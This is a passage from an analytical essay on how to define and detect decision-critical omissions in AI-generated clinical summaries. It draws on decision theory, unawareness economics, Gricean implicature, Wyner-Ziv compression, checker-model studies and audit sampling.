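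A second model may not help much as a checker if it has the same priorities as the first. In this experiment, models from the same developer were not consistently more alike in what they kept than models from different developers. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compares the actions that 12 models and 25 physicians chose in 50 clinical cases. Depending on the pair, two models chose the same action in 60–92% of cases, two physicians in 38–82%, and a model and a physician in 28–76%. The physicians' overall agreement, measured by a version of kappa for many raters, was only 0.244. Weights that matched one doctor's priorities exactly could therefore be wrong for another doctor reading the summary.

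## Can a reader's needs be written down in advance?

Decision loss penalizes a summary for leaving out the allergy and not for leaving out the bunion operation, but only after somebody has described the reader. Using it to define which omissions are decision-critical requires five premises:

1. Somebody can list the decisions the reader will make.
2. Somebody can state the cost of each possible outcome.
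3. The available probabilities of sources and outcomes are good enough to use.
4. The reader interprets the summary correctly, including what it leaves out.
5. Estimating the loss costs less than it saves.

If all five are true, an omission is decision-critical when it raises the reader's expected loss by more than a set tolerance. A developer can then write down what the reader needs before the program summarizes anything. If only the last is false, the definition is correct but takes too many resources to apply.

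### Decisions the reader hasn't thought of

People often read a record to find out what they should be asking. Suppose a patient has had a cough for months, and a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic. The record mentions that the patient keeps pigeons. This detail doesn't matter to the antibiotic decision, so a summary written for that decision could omit it. But some pigeon keepers develop bird fancier's lung, an immune reaction to proteins from the birds, and the main treatment is to avoid the birds. The doctor might think of this disease after reading about the pigeons, but would have no reason to after reading only the summary.

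Economists call this problem unawareness. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, define it as a lack of conception rather than of information. Someone who is unaware of a fact can't ask about it, as someone who was only uncertain could. In their example, a builder warns a buyer that digging near a railway station may or may not uncover an unexploded wartime bomb. The warning is true whatever happens, so it carries no information, but the buyer can now ask every builder what dealing with a bomb would cost. Similarly, the line "Contact with birds: not recorded" would reveal almost nothing about the patient but could still change the treatment. Decision loss gives such a line no value, because it assumes a reader who already has every possibility in mind.

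The survey *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes models in which each level of awareness has its own set of possible states of the world. Projections map states in the richer sets to states in the poorer ones. For a doctor who isn't thinking about birds, a pigeon keeper and an otherwise identical patient correspond to the same state. If a developer asks this doctor which facts matter, the doctor won't mention birds.

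But the list doesn't have to come from the reader alone. Pram and Schipper design an auction procedure in which participants report their costs and a mediator tells everyone which considerations the others have raised. The participants then revise their reports, and the process repeats until nobody has anything to add. Similarly, a doctor could tell a summarizer what decision the summary is for, and the summarizer could list considerations the doctor hadn't mentioned. The doctor would then revise the request. The summarizer may well connect pigeons with a cough when a tired doctor doesn't, but the summary will still omit the pigeons if both miss the connection.

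Another approach is to describe a type of care instead of predicting individual decisions. HL7's *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide*, a standard for exchanging health records, specifies a "minimal and non-exhaustive" set of data for treating patients who unexpectedly need care abroad. Sections on allergies, medications and health problems are required. The optional social history section has set formats for tobacco and alcohol use. It also allows other observations, but those formats would not prompt anyone to mention pigeons.

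### Whose costs, and how large

An omission can harm one person and help another. If a summary for a life insurer omits a patient's history of depression, the insurer may charge too little. Decision loss is then positive if calculated with the insurer's costs, even though the patient saves money. A developer can report the loss for each party separately, which avoids putting their losses on a common scale. But the formula doesn't determine whose interests the summary should serve, so someone still has to decide.

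People also find costs hard to state. Few doctors could say how many needless changes of antibiotic are as bad as one severe allergic reaction. Their choices still reveal limits. Let C be the harm from a reaction, W the harm from withholding penicillin needlessly, and p the chance of an allergy. Withholding is better when

p × C > (1 − p) × W, or C / W > (1 − p) / p

A doctor who withholds penicillin at a 10% risk is acting as if C is at least 9 times W. If the same doctor prescribes it at a 2% risk, C is at most 49 times W. With W set at 5, C is between 45 and 245, so a summary that never mentions allergies has a decision loss of between 0.9 and 4.9. If the hospital tolerates a loss of up to 0.5, the omission is critical wherever C falls in this range.

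This method assumes that the doctor's choices reflect harm to patients, but they might reflect habit or fear of blame. Doctors who disagree about importance would also produce different ranges, so a fact could be critical for one and not for another.

### Probabilities for rare and new cases

A hospital that doesn't know how common allergies are among its patients can use a range of rates instead. With C at 100 and W at 5, omitting the allergy causes a decision loss between 1 and 4.8 for any allergy rate from 1% to 10%. A rough estimate is therefore enough to call the omission critical.

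Rough estimates are harder to get for facts that rarely appear in the data. Bedi and colleagues' omission detector needs at least 19 labelled documents to set its thresholds for a 15% risk target with 95% confidence. About two thirds of random sets of 19 patients would include nobody with the allergy.

A possibility has no probability until somebody thinks of it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) discusses reverse Bayesianism, a rule Karni and Vierø proposed for adding a new possibility, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. For example, suppose a doctor thinks a cough is twice as likely to be viral as bacterial, then learns about bird fancier's lung and gives it a probability of 10%. The other two become 60% and 30%. The rule doesn't determine the 10%, so a developer can't use it to calculate the value of the pigeon entry in advance. The entry may also be ordinary evidence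 about the older possibilities, in which case their ratio changes.

### Silence as a message

A reader has to interpret what a summary leaves out as well as what it contains. Suppose a program never invents an allergy and mentions a share *r* of the real ones. If the summary mentions no allergy, Bayes' rule gives

P(allergy | silence) = 0.02 × (1 − r) / [0.02 × (1 − r) + 0.98]

The doctor can prescribe penicillin, with a loss of 100 if the patient is allergic, or first check the full record, with a loss of 0.5.

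| Share of allergies the program reports | Chance of an allergy after silence | Expected harm from prescribing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | Prescribe |
| 90% | 0.20% | 0.20 | Prescribe |
| 50% | 1.01% | 1.01 | Check |
| 0% | 2% | 2 | Check |

The summary's wording can be identical in all four rows, so not mentioning an allergy means "no allergy" only under a convention that the doctor knows. The doctor should check whenever the program reports fewer than about 75% of allergies.

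People rely on such conventions in ordinary language. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the purpose requires. In his example, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only the student's English and attendance. The reader infers that the student is bad at philosophy, because the teacher would otherwise have mentioned any talent for it. In relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later derived a similar result from the expectation that a message is worth the effort of processing it. A doctor who applies these expectations to a fluent AI summary will assume that it would have mentioned a dangerous allergy. That assumption is reasonable when a careful colleague wrote the summary, but it may not be when an AI did.

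Economists have studied games where a seller can prove a product's quality or stay silent. In theory, the seller with the best product reveals its quality, so buyers conclude that a silent seller has something worse. The next-best seller then has a reason to speak, and so on until only the worst stays silent. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows that this reasoning works when buyers are fully aware but can fail when they are not, because a buyer who has never thought about a feature won't notice that the seller hasn't mentioned it.

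Even aware readers may infer too little from an omission. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) notes that receivers in earlier experiments remained too optimistic about information that senders withheld. *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025) tested the theory with buyers who were unaware of one of a product's two features. The results matched the prediction, but mainly because buyers became confused when sellers naively mentioned the unfamiliar feature. These games involve sellers with a motive to hide flaws, so they are only indirect evidence about doctors reading summaries.

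The best reply is to make the convention for missing entries explicit. In the current version of its standard, HL7 requires a reason whenever the section on allergies, medications or health problems has no entries. Reasons include "unavailable" and "notasked", and there are separate codes for no known allergy and no information available. For optional data, however, the program leaves the item out. HL7 lists three possible explanations for such a gap, and the reader can't tell which applies: the data don't exist, the program isn't allowed to share them, or they aren't pertinent to the summary.

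When a convention requires a summary to state something explicitly, the statement also has to be true. A program that writes "no known allergies" when nobody asked the patient about allergies replaces an omission with an error of commission.

### What the reader already knows

A reader's own knowledge can complete a message. Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv worked out the compression theory for this in 1976. Let K be what the reader knows, which the summarizer can't see. For long blocks of sources, the lowest possible rate is

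min [I(X; Z) − I(K; Z)]

The minimum is over all rules that let a reader who combines Z with K keep the average distortion within the limit. The second term is the part of the message that the reader could have predicted, so the summarizer doesn't have to send it.

Suppose a drug comes in eight equally likely doses from 10 to 80 mg, and a patient's dose never changes by more than one step a month. Naming the dose takes 3 bits. A program could label the doses red, green, blue, red, green, blue, red, green and send only the color, which takes at most 1.58 bits. A doctor who remembers last month's dose of 40 mg and reads "green" knows that the dose is now 50 mg. To rely on this code, the program needs information that the doctor remembers last month's dose, but not the dose itself. To a substitute doctor who doesn't know last month's dose, "green" could mean 20, 50 or 80 mg.

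Whether a clinical note omits anything depends on who reads it. The instruction "continue the usual dose" is complete for the patient's regular doctor, who knows the dose, but can become incomplete when another doctor takes over. The safest approach is to write summaries for the least informed likely reader, although this makes them longer.

The same difference affects how well people can check AI notes. A doctor reviewing a scribe's draft has usually just spoken to the patient, while someone who opens the note months later has no memory of the consultation to check it against. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. However, in the study of planted errors in patient messages,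 physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

### The circularity of checking

Calculating decision loss for one patient requires comparing the summary with the source. If the doctor has to read the source to check whether the summary is safe, the summary saves no time.

Questioning the summary doesn't remove the problem because, as Chen and colleagues argue, confirming that nothing is missing requires producing the full list.

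Showing readers only the important parts of the source helps less when the source is long, because Bedi and colleagues' system had to flag most of the sentences in long documents. Even with the flags, clinicians found only 60.3% of the omissions. Readers can miss dropped words even when the surrounding text makes the gap evident. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of such gaps.

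Having another model check the summary against the source works only if that model notices what is missing. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026. Jev is a commercial model for making quick decisions inside AI agents. It picks one of several options in about 0.2 seconds without writing out any reasoning. The researchers gave it a log of people joining and leaving projects and asked which projects one person belonged to at the end.

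When the researchers added a correct one-line summary, Jev answered correctly every time. With a stale summary that omitted the person's last update, Jev chose the outdated answer in 61–100% of the cases that offered it, depending on the log, even though the full log was still in its input.

Jev also did badly when asked directly whether the summary was correct. It accepted 91% of correct summaries but rejected only 62% of stale ones. When summaries omitted one of two updates in a log of 16,000 to 20,000 tokens, Jev rejected between 0% and 7% of them. It could find any single entry in logs of that length, so length alone doesn't explain the failure.

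Jev's confidence identified its own mistakes with an AUROC of 0.83, but for mistakes caused by a stale summary the AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing. Yang and colleagues also trained similar open models to hand doubtful questions to a stronger model, but these models still handed off only 3–9% of the errors caused by stale summaries.

Letting Qwen3.8-27B reason in writing first raised the share of stale summaries it rejected from 74% to 95%. These tests used logs of up to 8,000 tokens, shorter than those on which Jev did worst. A stale summary is also easier to catch than a missing allergy, because it contains a result that contradicts the log.

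### Asking, declaring, linking and sampling

Asking readers what decision they face before summarizing addresses several of these objections. In an extension of the compression problem that Mahmood and Wagner study, the encoder also receives the tolerance for loss at the last moment. A reader could similarly specify the decision and how much loss is acceptable. The source has to remain available until the reader does this, and a model given the question can still omit the answer, as the compressors in the earlier tests did.

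A summary can also state what it leaves out, for example "Social history not included", so that the reader can ask for it. The heading might even remind a doctor to ask about birds. But a program can reliably report only the omissions it makes by rule. If it drops an allergy by mistake, it probably won't list allergies as omitted. The buyers' confusion in Li and Schipper's experiment also suggests that naming an unfamiliar topic without explaining it can backfire.

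Links to the source make statements easier to check, but an omitted fact leaves no statement to attach a link to. Readers also may not follow the links. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people used a search engine with and without AI summaries and clicked on slightly fewer results with the summaries. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier research that also found people less likely to click on links after seeing an AI summary. A link beside an empty "Allergies" heading would be more useful for omissions, since it would lead to the place where the fact should be.

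Auditing a sample is the best answer to the circularity, because clinicians can read a limited number of sources in full and apply the results to thousands of later summaries. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions. Six physicians also wrote notes by hand for those six cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the items weren't critical to safety, but physicians may also habitually overlook something important.

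A random sample of 50 patients has a 36% chance of including nobody with the allergy, so an audit of that size could easily approve a program that never mentions allergies. An audit needs 149 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one patient with the allergy. The result also depends on the auditor. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a company's AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

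Auditors can plant rare cases instead of waiting for them. Chen and colleagues used a similar method on AI-written software tests, discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. Wrongful rejections of other correct programs fell from 58–92% to at most 5%, although only 5–39% of the sets were kept. A hospital could insert an allergy into test records and refuse to buy any summarizer that left it out. This would catch a missing allergy but probably not the missing pigeons, because somebody has to think of a fact before planting it.
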